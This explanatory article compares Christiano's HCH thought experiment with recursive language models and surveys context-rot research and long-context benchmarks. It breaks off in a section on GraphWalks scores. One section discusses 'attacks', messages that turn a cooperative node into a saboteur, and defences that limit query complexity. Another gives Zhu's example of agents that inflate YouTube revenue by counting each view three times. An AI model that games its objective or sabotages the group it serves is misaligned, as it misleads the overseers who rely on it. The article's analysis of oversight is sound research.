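# Context-window limits and bounded deliberation time in HCH

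## HCH and recursive language models

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. It is about answering hard questions with many short stretches of human thought. Each person has little time to think but may hand parts of their question to copies of themselves, who can do the same. A recursive language model (RLM) is working software that lets a language model such as GPT-5 deal with a text too long for it to read. The model writes small programs that search the text and pass pieces of it to other model calls.

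HCH and recursive language models (RLMs) have a similar structure. In both, a node (one human in HCH, one model call in an RLM) handles part of a problem and relies on other nodes for the rest. Each human has limited time, and each model call has limited room for text. Researchers have built and measured RLMs, but nobody can build HCH. To the extent that the two limits have similar effects, results on RLMs bear on the old question of whether many tightly limited nodes in HCH can reach answers that none could reach alone.

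### Humans consulting copies of themselves

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in January 2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. The imitated Hugh therefore consults another imitated Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano called this the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. He did not expect anyone to run it, but offered it as an ideal that real systems might approximate, for instance by training a prediction algorithm to guess what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm.

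This definition doesn't fix how long Hugh may think. In a comment under Christiano's post, Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, HCH(h, t), where h is the human and t is the time each copy of h gets. The limit t covers only a node's own thinking. When a node makes a subcall, which hands a question to a new node and returns only the answer, its clock stops until the answer arrives. Harth noted that nobody can carry out the scheme literally, because doing so would require freezing time in this way and having infinitely many copies of the same person.

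Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break thinking into small, separate tasks, explains in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* why a node's clock has to stop while the node waits for its subcalls. If waiting used up a node's time, the whole tree would have no more time than the root, the node that receives the original question and returns the final answer. Subcalls would then gain very little.

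Ought's example is "What is 351 * 5019?", with fifteen minutes for each human. The root could ask three new nodes for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add their answers (1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019) to get 1,761,669. The node with 300 × 5019 might make a subcall for 3 × 5019 and append two zeros to the answer, 15,057. Nobody below the root needs to know what the products are for. The example only illustrates the mechanics, since a person with a pencil could do the multiplication alone in fifteen minutes, and arithmetic is unusually easy to split into subquestions.

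In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the reader has fifteen minutes at a computer and up to 100 fast copies who each get fifteen minutes too. If each of those copies has 100 more, the tree holds 10,101 people, counting the root. Together they think for about 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody thinks for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted the pieces small so that machine-learning systems would have explicit steps to imitate. Someone who studies a subject for a year retains much of what they learn along the way, but a fresh copy of that person has only what they knew at the outset and whatever the question tells them.

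In a comment under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked whether the process ever stops, since if the real Hugh responds to a question by consulting the machine, the imitated Hugh must do so as well. Vaniver replied that it depends on Hugh's policy. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and no work gets done, but if he answers what he can and splits only what he finds too complicated, the tree should end. In Vaniver's example, the root Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for a proof of each. The Hugh given lemma A asks for three smaller lemmas, and one of the Hughs below him finds his lemma easy and writes out a proof. Because the branches do not communicate, they might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

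Christiano conceded the related point that if questions can lead back to themselves, many different input-output behaviours satisfy the definition of HCH even for a fixed human, and some of them may be bad. So what HCH(h, t) can do depends at least as much on how h splits questions as on t.

Nobody can read a book in fifteen minutes, let alone answer a question about it in that time. To handle long inputs, Ought also uses pointers, which are references to data that a node can pass on, or open in part, without reading all of it. A node asked to summarise a book can read the first few sentences and pass a reference to the rest to another node. Without pointers, the tree could not even sort a list of a million elements, because the list would not fit into the message to the root.

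### A prompt the model does not read

Language models read and write text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can attend to at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's holds a million. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens is enough for ten copies of the first Harry Potter book. Large codebases and document collections are much longer than that. Even when the input fits in the window, accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, which researchers call context rot.

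A common way to work around the context-window limit is compaction, in which a program replaces a filled context with a summary so that the model can continue. The summary may leave out a detail that matters later. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, who devised RLMs, instead kept the full text outside the model. They described the method in a blog post in October 2025 and in a paper that December. Metavert's *Recursive Language Models* (2026) dates the paper's third version to May 2026 and notes that independent head-to-head replications were still scarce in October.

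An RLM needs no change to the model itself. The new part is a program around the model, built on a REPL (short for read-eval-print loop). This is a programming session that runs each piece of code as it arrives, shows what the code prints, and keeps the code's variables for next time. In the May 2026 version, the procedure that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab call Algorithm 1 runs like this:

1. The program opens a REPL and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. It also adds a function that lets code call a language model.
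2. It gives the root some metadata about the prompt, such as its type and its length in characters. This description has a constant size, so it stays short however long the prompt is.
3. The root writes code, and the REPL runs it. The code might print the first lines of the prompt, search for a keyword, or cut the text into slices.
4. The code may also send a slice to a model together with a question. That is a subcall, and its answer goes into a variable.
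5. The program adds the code to the root's history, along with a short prefix of whatever the code printed. The full output stays in the REPL.
6. The root writes more code, and the cycle repeats until the code sets a variable called Final. The program then returns the contents of that variable as the answer.

Because printed output is cut short, the root has to leave long strings in variables and refer to them by name, much as a human in HCH handles a pointer. Otherwise, it could fill its window on the first turn by printing the entire prompt. The number of turns is also limited. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds c tokens of code and visible output, the root gets at most K/c turns. At 5,000 tokens a turn, a window of 272,000 tokens allows about 54.

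There is no such ceiling on subcalls, because a loop of three or four lines can launch thousands. The number of subcalls varies a good deal between models. In sample runs, GPT-5 made around ten for a simple task, while Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, made hundreds or thousands. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab therefore added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions, telling it to batch its material into pieces of roughly 200,000 characters.

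One of their recorded runs illustrates the whole cycle. The prompt held 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about thirty times GPT-5's context window. The question described a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who had won the beauty pageant at its thirteenth anniversary. GPT-5, as the root, guessed from its own knowledge which stew and which part of the Philippines were involved, and wrote code to search for those names. The search found a promising snippet in one document. The root sent that document to a subcall, which returned a name, and then used two more subcalls to check the details and trim the name to the required form. The answer was right, and the run cost about eight cents.

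This looks less like HCH than the multiplication example does, because the tree hardly had to divide any reasoning. The root located the document with a keyword search and a good guess, and three subcalls did the close reading. When every line of the input matters, a search like this is not enough, and the code has to send the whole text through subcalls piece by piece.

### How deep the recursion goes

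Recursion depth counts the levels of subcalls below the root. At depth 0, the root has the REPL and the stored prompt but can't make subcalls, so it can use only code and the output it prints. At depth 1, the code can call a model, but that model has no REPL and just reads the slice it receives and answers. From depth 2 on, a subcall can start a complete RLM, which has its own session and variables and can make further subcalls. The code then has two functions, a faster one for a single model call and a slower one for a full RLM. At the deepest permitted level, the slower function falls back to a single call.

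Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested RLMs at recursion depths up to 3. Christiano's definition of HCH sets no maximum depth, so a tree ends only where its humans stop asking questions. Every node in HCH is also the same person, whereas in the GPT-5 experiments, GPT-5 is the root and sends its subcalls to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

### The comparison

In this comparison, a model call's context window corresponds to the human's time limit in HCH. Both limit how much one node can take in and work out before it answers. Anything the system achieves beyond that limit must come from how its nodes divide the question and combine the answers.

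No published work seems to draw this comparison explicitly, and it remains a hypothesis that may hold for some purposes and fail for others. The closest is prerat's blog post *The Window is One Work Week*, which calls the context window the natural "unit of time" for a language model. Prerat assumes that people think at the pace of speech, about 150 words a minute, and counts one token per word. A usable window of 200,000 tokens then equals about twenty hours, or very roughly a working week of focused thinking. The post advises programmers who want their projects to suit AI agents, and it does not mention HCH or RLMs. The conversion also fits writing better than reading. Prerat acknowledges that models read input at an entirely different speed, and a subcall in an RLM may read hundreds of thousands of characters to write a single line.

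## Why each human in HCH gets little time

The time limit makes each human in HCH weaker. The case for it is based on the cost of training and on safety, and Christiano does not defend it as a way to get better answers. Capability amplification is his term for building a stronger system out of many copies of a weaker one. Replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he agreed that amplification works no better than letting one human think for arbitrarily long. He did not find this a strong objection, because he expects even people with little time to eventually converge on good enough answers.

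### Short sessions and training data

Christiano hoped that trained systems would approximate HCH, for instance by learning to predict what a human would do. Each session with a real person then supplies one labelled example, pairing what the person saw with what they did. According to Yudkowsky, the simulated people in Christiano's plan run for only a day because researchers could not collect enough labelled examples if each one took a month.

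Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can complete 8,000 fifteen-minute sessions, 250 eight-hour sessions, or twelve month-long sessions. If training required a million examples, one per session, collecting them would take 125 person-years with fifteen-minute sessions and more than 80,000 person-years with month-long sessions.

Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticising a straw version of the plan, and Christiano said that the critique misdescribed his current beliefs. But in his next reply, Christiano did not dispute the point about labelled cases. The argument also depends on recorded sessions supplying most of the training data. A model that has already learned from large amounts of human writing, some of it the product of years of thought, might need far fewer sessions.

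None of these reasons requires the limit to be fifteen minutes. In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano mentions limits of twenty seconds, an hour, eight hours and a day, and says that the choice could be arbitrary. The twenty-second case is a toy example in which a person has to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, with the help of an assistant that can't answer the question directly. The person asks how to measure solubility, then asks how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water, and learns that it is 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. Sugar is therefore about six times more soluble. Twenty seconds is enough here because somebody already knows the answer to each smaller question.

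Some tasks can't be done under a short time limit, however many copies take part. Christiano imagines that his brain encodes a random function f. If someone gives him a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, he can state the value of f for that string. Nobody can find the value any other way. In fifteen minutes he can hear at most 900 digits. Since f is random, its values on shorter strings give no information about its value on a string of 901 digits, so consulting more copies doesn't help. Real human knowledge is rarely this unstructured, but a skill that only works after long exposure to a problem would raise the same difficulty.

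Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the safety reason for limiting time. Zhu places a simple AI assistant in each node, where the original definition has a human. If the assistant gets little time to reflect on each question, its overseers can trust that it is too limited to do anything dangerous that they would fail to recognise. They can then train it to be corrigible, meaning cautious about whether it is helping and willing to accept correction, before combining many copies into something more capable.

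### Time, visible workspace and subcalls

Ought's scheme also limits how much of a workspace each human can see at once and how many subcalls the whole tree can make. A workspace is the document a human works in, which holds the question, the subquestions asked so far and their answers. Both limits are easy to confuse with the time limit.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
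| Time limit | How long one human thinks | 15 minutes | Affordable training examples, easier oversight |
| Visible workspace | How much one human sees at once | One page of a book | A finite policy to learn |
| Subcall budget | How many calls the tree makes | 100 calls | The work has to end |

Ought wants the visible part of the workspace to have a fixed, finite size so that the human's policy is finite too. The policy specifies what the human would do in response to anything they might see. If a screen shows 1,000 characters and each can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible screens. That is too many to list, but a model that imitates the human has a fixed range of inputs to cover. If the visible part had no size limit, there would always be longer inputs for which the human's behaviour was unspecified.

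A time limit also restricts reading, though less exactly. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 3,600 words in 15 minutes, and fewer if the text is difficult. But a small workspace does not limit how long a person can think, since they could spend a year on a single line.

### From one human to a chain and a tree

Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to H, a human worker who has fifteen minutes. The simplest procedure, f(x, n) = H(x), gives the task to one worker and returns the answer, so it can only solve tasks that a person can solve in fifteen minutes.

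Iteration puts several workers in a row. With three calls, Ought writes it as

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost H acts first. This worker sees the task, learns that two calls remain after this one, and starts with no notes. Each later worker gets the task and the previous worker's notes. For 351 × 5019, the first might record that 300 × 5019 is 1,505,700. The second adds 50 × 5019 to reach 1,756,650, and the third adds the last 5,019 to get 1,761,669.

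Ought considers a chain of workers who pass on notes much more powerful than a single call, because the chain can sketch and revise as often as it needs to. This works only if each worker has time to read the old notes and write new ones. If reading takes five minutes and writing takes three, a 15-minute session leaves seven minutes for new work. Those eight minutes would hardly matter in an eight-hour session, so very short limits waste a larger share of the total time.

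Recursion lets workers make subcalls, which Ought writes as f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n). The tree in the earlier multiplication example splits 351 × 5019 into three products this way. If n has no upper bound, the result is HCH. Ought keeps n finite because it wants a guarantee that some finite amount of computation is enough to reach any achievable solution quality on any task.

A tree can also finish much sooner than a chain. Ought's tree of 10,101 people could finish in 45 minutes if every node sent out all its subcalls at once. In a chain, the same people would need about 2,525 hours.

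A tree can do anything a chain can, since a node can write down its partial progress and pass it on in a single subcall. Zhu argues from this that if HCH can emulate one person thinking for a long time, it can emulate teams of such people, then teams of teams, and eventually the cognitive labour of an economy the size of the United States. The argument depends on emulating that one person, which works to the extent that short notes can carry what the person would otherwise have kept in their head.

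### Stopping the clock for real people

In the thought experiment, it is easy to stop a node's clock during subcalls, since the answers arrive instantly. With real people, Ought sees three options:

1. Pause the timer and let the person wait. They can go on thinking in the meantime, so someone who waits two hours for an answer effectively gets two extra hours.
2. Pause the timer and bring in a new worker when the answer arrives. One worker handles everything up to the first subcall, another handles everything from there to the second, and so on. Each of them loses whatever the previous worker knew but did not write down.
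3. Have the person write a simple program that combines the answers, and then leave. "Add the three results" would do for the multiplication. It would not do for a mathematician who needs to see whether a lemma turned out to be true before deciding what to try next.

Ought prefers the second option and thinks the loss is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes in the workspace. Under this arrangement, a root that makes three subcalls in sequence needs four workers.

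Ought later suggests going further and giving each worker fifteen minutes to take a single action, such as asking one subquestion or editing one note. A question that takes three subcalls and a final reply could then get up to an hour of human time, though no individual would think for more than fifteen minutes. The time limit would then restrict how much thinking can happen without anyone writing it down.

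### Budgets for subcalls

To enforce the limit on calls, Ought gives each workspace a budget. A human who makes a subcall decides how much of the budget it may use. The subcall returns its answer with a record of how much it used, and the system deducts that amount. For example, if the root has 100 calls and allows up to 40 for computing 300 × 5019, but the work takes only two, the root has 98 left.

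Budgets stop the infinite regress in which every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. They also require people to guess how hard a question is before anyone has worked on it. In a variant where workspaces stay open after the first answer, Ought proposes giving each subquestion a small share of the budget at first and increasing it if more work seems worthwhile. Someone then has to reopen the subquestion and take the larger budget into account.

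Capping the number of subcalls per node and the number of levels has a similar effect. In a comment on Christiano's original HCH post, cousin_it asked what a ten-level tree could achieve if each human had one day and could send ten queries to the next level. If everyone uses all ten queries, the tree contains 1,111,111,111 humans, who together think for about three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic.

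If each human in that tree had fifteen minutes instead of an eight-hour day, the total thinking time would fall by a factor of 32. In theory, two more levels of subcalls would more than make up for the loss, but no number of extra levels would give any single human the time to learn calculus.

### Passing on what nobody has read

Ought creates pointers by nesting messages inside each other. Someone who asks "What is 300 * 5019?" can put square brackets around part of the question. The next human sees a pointer in place of that part and can open it or pass it on unopened. The root of an RLM can similarly pass on parts of its stored prompt.

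The root can get Ought's list of a million elements sorted without reading it. One way is to split the list in half, ask for a sorted version of each half, and merge the results. After about twenty rounds of halving, each piece contains a single element. The merging takes up to about twenty million comparisons, each of which requires someone to open just two elements. At one minute per comparison, that is more than 330,000 hours of work, so keeping the visible workspace small requires a very large subcall budget.

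Ought's example of summarising a book treats the book as a linked list, in which each piece of text comes with a pointer to the next. If each human reads one page of a 300-page book and passes on the rest, the subcalls are nested 300 deep. Repeatedly splitting the book in half needs only about nine levels. Either way, each summary has to be short enough for the human above to read, so details are lost as summaries are passed up.

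A page with arrows to the previous and next pages works just as well as visible pointers. Ought describes this as a combination of pointers and edits. Without edits, every page the human opens stays in the workspace, so the workspace only grows. An edit replaces the old page with the new one, which keeps the visible part small. But a worker who takes over later sees only the current version and can't tell how it came about.

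When a human decides what to do without opening a pointer, the system can also store that decision and reuse it for anything that might lie behind the pointer. For example, one decision about how to start measuring the length of a list covers lists of every kind. This reduces the number of human sessions, which was the reason for keeping them short.

### Protecting humans from what they read

Christiano has a stronger reason for limiting what each node sees. In *Universality and security amplification*, he worries about attacks, which are messages that make a cooperative person stop cooperating. A clever argument might persuade a copy of him to sabotage the group. Showing the same argument to ten copies would not help, because all ten would fall for it. He hopes that effective attacks must be fairly complex, and that the group can break every question into pieces too simple to contain one.

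To make this precise, he imagines a process that generates random questions and writes μ(Q) for the probability that it generates Q. The complexity of a question is k(Q) = −log μ(Q), so less likely questions are more complex. Half the time, the process first generates some other question and then outputs a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. Suppose a subquestion Q′ can arise from many questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each of which has N subquestions. Then

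μ(Q′) > Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Suppose each question has N subquestions, and a subquestion Q′ could have come from any of several questions Qᵢ. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could help determine whether something caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If no single Qᵢ accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability, Q′ is more likely than any of them, and therefore simpler. With 16 subquestions per question, each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original, because 1/32 is 2⁻⁵. Christiano is sure this isn't the right definition of complexity, but he expects that a better one exists.

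Christiano also estimates how many questions people could check for attacks. Ten people who each try one every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would check about two million a year. If they deliberately look for attacks, he suspects they would find them ten to a thousand times as often as by random sampling. A year of their work might then be equivalent to checking between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

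This is a far tighter restriction than fifteen minutes of reading. Eight words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10³² combinations. Christiano has in mind the most likely queries, so ordinary questions could be somewhat longer, but a human can read thousands of words in fifteen minutes, so the time limit by itself offers little protection of this kind. If the set of permitted questions is small enough, time hardly matters, because people could answer each question once, spending as long on it as they could, and store the answers in a lookup table for the tree to use.

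Giving each human little time means losing some human abilities. A translator may know French well without being able to explain how they get from a French sentence to an English one. If no human in the tree can look at the whole sentence, the quality of the translation falls. After enough rounds of amplification, nobody may know any French, and the best advice may be to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss. He leaves open whether enough copies of such an "impoverished overseer" could still form arbitrarily smart groups or would get stuck.

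When each person sees only a small part of the work, it is also harder for anyone to notice that the group as a whole is going wrong. Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with no idea of the global picture. Yudkowsky objects that good intentions can only guide what a person understands, and he doubts that such people could learn to understand advanced mathematics. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents may propose increasing views, and another may pursue that by counting every view three times.

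Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, and that he wants to combine agents without introducing those pressures. Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree of workspaces into a data structure that humans can inspect through pointers. But each person would still see only a small part of the tree, so they would already need to be good at combining small pieces of reasoning to find out why the tree combined them badly.

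## What a context window limits, and context rot

The designers of an HCH tree can set the time limit to suit their training budget or safety concerns. The size of a context window is an engineering limit that depends on how long the model's training texts were and how much memory the provider will allocate to each request. A model can't take in a text longer than its context window, and it starts to make more mistakes well before the text reaches that length.

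### The hard ceiling

The context window is a hard limit on prompt length. If a prompt doesn't fit, the provider's software rejects it or cuts part of it before the model starts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab gave GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens, questions about 1,000-document collections of 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 scored zero without a program to help it. A perfect reader with the same window would also have scored zero, so the score doesn't measure how well GPT-5 reads.

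The model's output also counts towards the window, so a prompt of 190,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window leaves only 10,000 for working out the answer and writing it down.

### Effective context

Effective context is the input length up to which a model stays accurate on a given task. The same model can handle much longer inputs on some tasks than on others. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab suggest that accuracy starts to fall at shorter lengths when the task is more complex, so a figure for effective context means little without the task it was measured on.

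Accuracy can fall on a longer text because of the length itself or because the text gives the reader more work to do. Someone who counts the spelling mistakes in a 500-page book will probably make more errors than someone who checks a five-page memo, but they also have a hundred times as much to check. To test whether length alone reduces accuracy, researchers have to keep the task the same and add only irrelevant text.

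### Chroma's experiments

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors work at Chroma, which makes retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in showing that models do better with short, well-chosen inputs. They did publish their code.

Hong and colleagues started from a standard test called needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text on other matters (the haystack) and asks the model a question that the needle answers. In the usual version, the question and the needle share most of their words, so the model can find the needle by matching words. Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some much further from it. They measured the closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent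 the meaning of a text. They then tested every combination of needle and haystack at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions.

Accuracy fell as the haystack grew, and it fell faster for the loosely worded needles. The better models found even those needles in short haystacks, so the needles were not too hard in themselves, and only the amount of irrelevant text changed.

The next experiment added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. One distractor contained a college professor's advice, and another contained the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. The Claude models often replied that they could find no answer,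 while the GPT models were the most likely to confidently give a wrong one.

All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. This is hard to explain, because an out-of-place sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble. The haystack's subject had a less regular effect. Among essays, models found needles about information retrieval more easily than needles about writing, but among scientific papers they found both kinds about equally well. Two subjects are too few to support a general rule.

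Hong and colleagues also tested models on 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full conversations averaged about 113,000 tokens, and a version with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did better on the short version. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history contained no dates for these events, although it did. Letting the models reason before answering improved their results on both versions, but they still did better on the short one. This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the needle tests, though it can't separate the harm caused by length from the added difficulty of finding the relevant parts.

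The simplest experiment asked models to copy a word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times, with one slightly different word in the sequence, such as "apples" among many instances of "apple". A one-line program would do this perfectly. Every model got worse as the sequence grew, and models placed the odd word correctly more often when it was near the beginning. Some Gemini models began producing words that were not in the input at around 500 to 750 words. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to copy "golden" 5,000 times but stopped partway to write that it needed a break and might go to the beach. The output grows with the input, so longer sequences take more copying, but the task hardly gets more difficult.

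### Taking the search away

In most of these experiments, a model that fails may have missed the relevant sentence, or found it and reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the necessary facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. The problems came from standard tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval), and from a test of their own in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and has to add up three of them.

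In a separate run, researchers asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with a window of 128,000 tokens, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly when the input was 30,000 tokens long. Its accuracy in solving the problems still fell by 24.2% compared with the short versions.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. One problem sets x1 to 100, sets x2 equal to x1, and asks for x3, which is x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it retrieves everything it needs and works out that x2 is 100, but a few lines later it writes that it has no value for x2 and can't find x3.

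Accuracy still fell when the spaces came before the facts, leaving the facts next to the question. With 30,000 spaces, it dropped by up to 20% for Llama and up to 17% for Mistral-7B, another small open model.

In the last version, Du and colleagues masked the filler, so the model could attend only to the facts and the question. This matched the short problem, except that the question came 30,000 positions later.

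| Test | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

On the programming test, Llama lost 50 points with masking and 19.4 with blank spaces, though I would have expected masking to lower its score less.

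Ordinary training never includes a long gap with nothing visible in it, so part of the damage may come from the input being unfamiliar.

Larger models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly but lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. Length alone can therefore seriously harm small models, but the evidence that it harms large ones is weaker. All of these models are at least a generation older than those of 2026.

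Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that tests their explanation. They had the model recite the relevant facts, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only the recited facts and the question. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without filler. The remedy works only when the model can already find the relevant facts and recite them accurately.

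### What is known of the causes

One likely cause is dilution. Each time a model produces a token, its attention mechanism gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one. Suppose one relevant token has a score that exceeds the score of each of n filler tokens by s. Its weight is then

eˢ / (eˢ + n)

To keep half of the total weight, the relevant token must outscore each of the n filler tokens by ln n, which is about 10.1 for 25,000 filler tokens and 13.8 for a million. The required lead grows slowly with n, and distractors make it harder to achieve because their scores are also high.

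Dilution can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy still fell when masking gave the filler a weight of zero. Du and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Chenxin An and others, who blame a bias in the positions that models encounter during training. A text of L tokens contains L − d pairs of tokens that are d positions apart. In a text of 8,000 tokens, 7,000 pairs are 1,000 positions apart, but only 100 are 7,900 apart. Models therefore get far less training in connecting distant tokens than nearby ones.

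This explanation fits the masking results well. It fits less well with the experiment that kept the facts next to the question, because the distance between them did not change. The model could still attend to the spaces in that experiment, so dilution may have lowered its performance. Both causes could well contribute, in proportions that differ between models.

An older finding, known as "lost in the middle", is that models use information less well when it is in the middle of a long input. But Hong and colleagues found no notable effect of position in their needle test, and Du and colleagues saw accuracy fall even when the facts were at the very beginning or end. Nobody has yet explained why shuffled haystacks are easier. Hong and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism behind any of their results and leave that question to researchers who study the inner workings of models.

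### How much of the input matters

The tests Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used to compare models differ mainly in how much of the input is relevant to the answer and how that amount grows with input length.

| Test | What bears on the answer | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | One phrase or number | 8,000 to 1 million | Holds up well within its window |
| BrowseComp-Plus | A few documents out of 1,000 | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 |
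| CodeQA | A fixed number of files | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 |
| OOLONG | Nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 |

S-NIAH, short for single needle in a haystack, has 50 tasks in which the model looks for a phrase or number in unrelated text. The model needs only that one item, however long the text becomes.

BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA also need a fixed amount of material, but the model has to combine several pieces of it. The 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions require facts from different documents, which are always in the collection. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large codebases. Some of its prompts exceed GPT-5's window, so the score of 24.0 reflects both code that GPT-5 couldn't read and code that it read badly.

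In OOLONG, the input is a long list of short questions. The model has to categorize each one and then combine the results, for example to find the most common category. If the list doubles, so does the number of judgements. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on inputs of 131,000 tokens, which fill less than half of its context window.

OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of list but asks about pairs of entries. A list of n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs and 2,000 entries make almost two million. The answer is itself a list, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab grade by F1. This score combines precision (the share of the model's items that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the model found):

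F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct list has 100 items and a model gives 50, of which 40 are right, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.53, or 53 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 at 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window. Qwen3-Coder, the open model in the same comparison, also scored 0.1.

Neither OOLONG score measures context rot alone, because the number of judgements grows with the input, and on OOLONG-Pairs the model may also have to write a long answer. GPT-5 might do badly on so many pairs even if it could use every token as easily as the first. However, how much a single node can handle depends on the combined effect, which appeared here at input lengths far below the hard limit.

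### Why finding one sentence proves little

Leading models can now find a single needle in more than a million tokens. This doesn't show that they can use a million tokens, because a model can pass a needle test while ignoring almost everything it reads. Similarly, a person with fifteen minutes and a good index can find one fact in a thick book, but that doesn't show they could summarise the book.

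Errors also add up when an answer depends on many lines. Suppose a model handles each line of its input correctly 99.9% of the time. It will be right just as often when the answer depends on a single line, but only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) when the answer depends on 1,000 lines and any mistake spoils it. Real tasks can be more forgiving, because some mistakes cancel out in a count. Still, a model that errs on one line in a thousand and one that errs on one in a million would look the same on a needle test but perform very differently on OOLONG.

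Many needles share words with the question, which makes them even easier to find. Hong and colleagues point to NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the needle have few words in common. For example, a question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to supply the fact that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores on NoLiMa fall markedly with length, although most of its questions also test knowledge of such facts. Another test, AbsenceBench, measures whether models can detect that a passage is missing. Matching words helps little there, and accuracy again falls as the input grows.

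### Windows and context rot in 2026

Models released after GPT-5 (2025) make better use of long inputs. Windows of a million tokens or more date back to at least early 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a million. Meta gave Llama 4 a window of 10 million in 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of a million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Filling that window once costs about $8 at the price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which is $8 per million input tokens.

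Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports accuracy at different context lengths on GraphWalks. This OpenAI test fills the window with a network of nodes and one-way links. The nodes have random strings of characters for names, so the model can't guess the answer from general knowledge. In one task, the model lists the parents of a node, meaning all the nodes that link to it. The other is a breadth-first search, in which the model follows links outward from a starting node and lists every node exactly a given number of steps away. The scores are F1 on a scale of 100.

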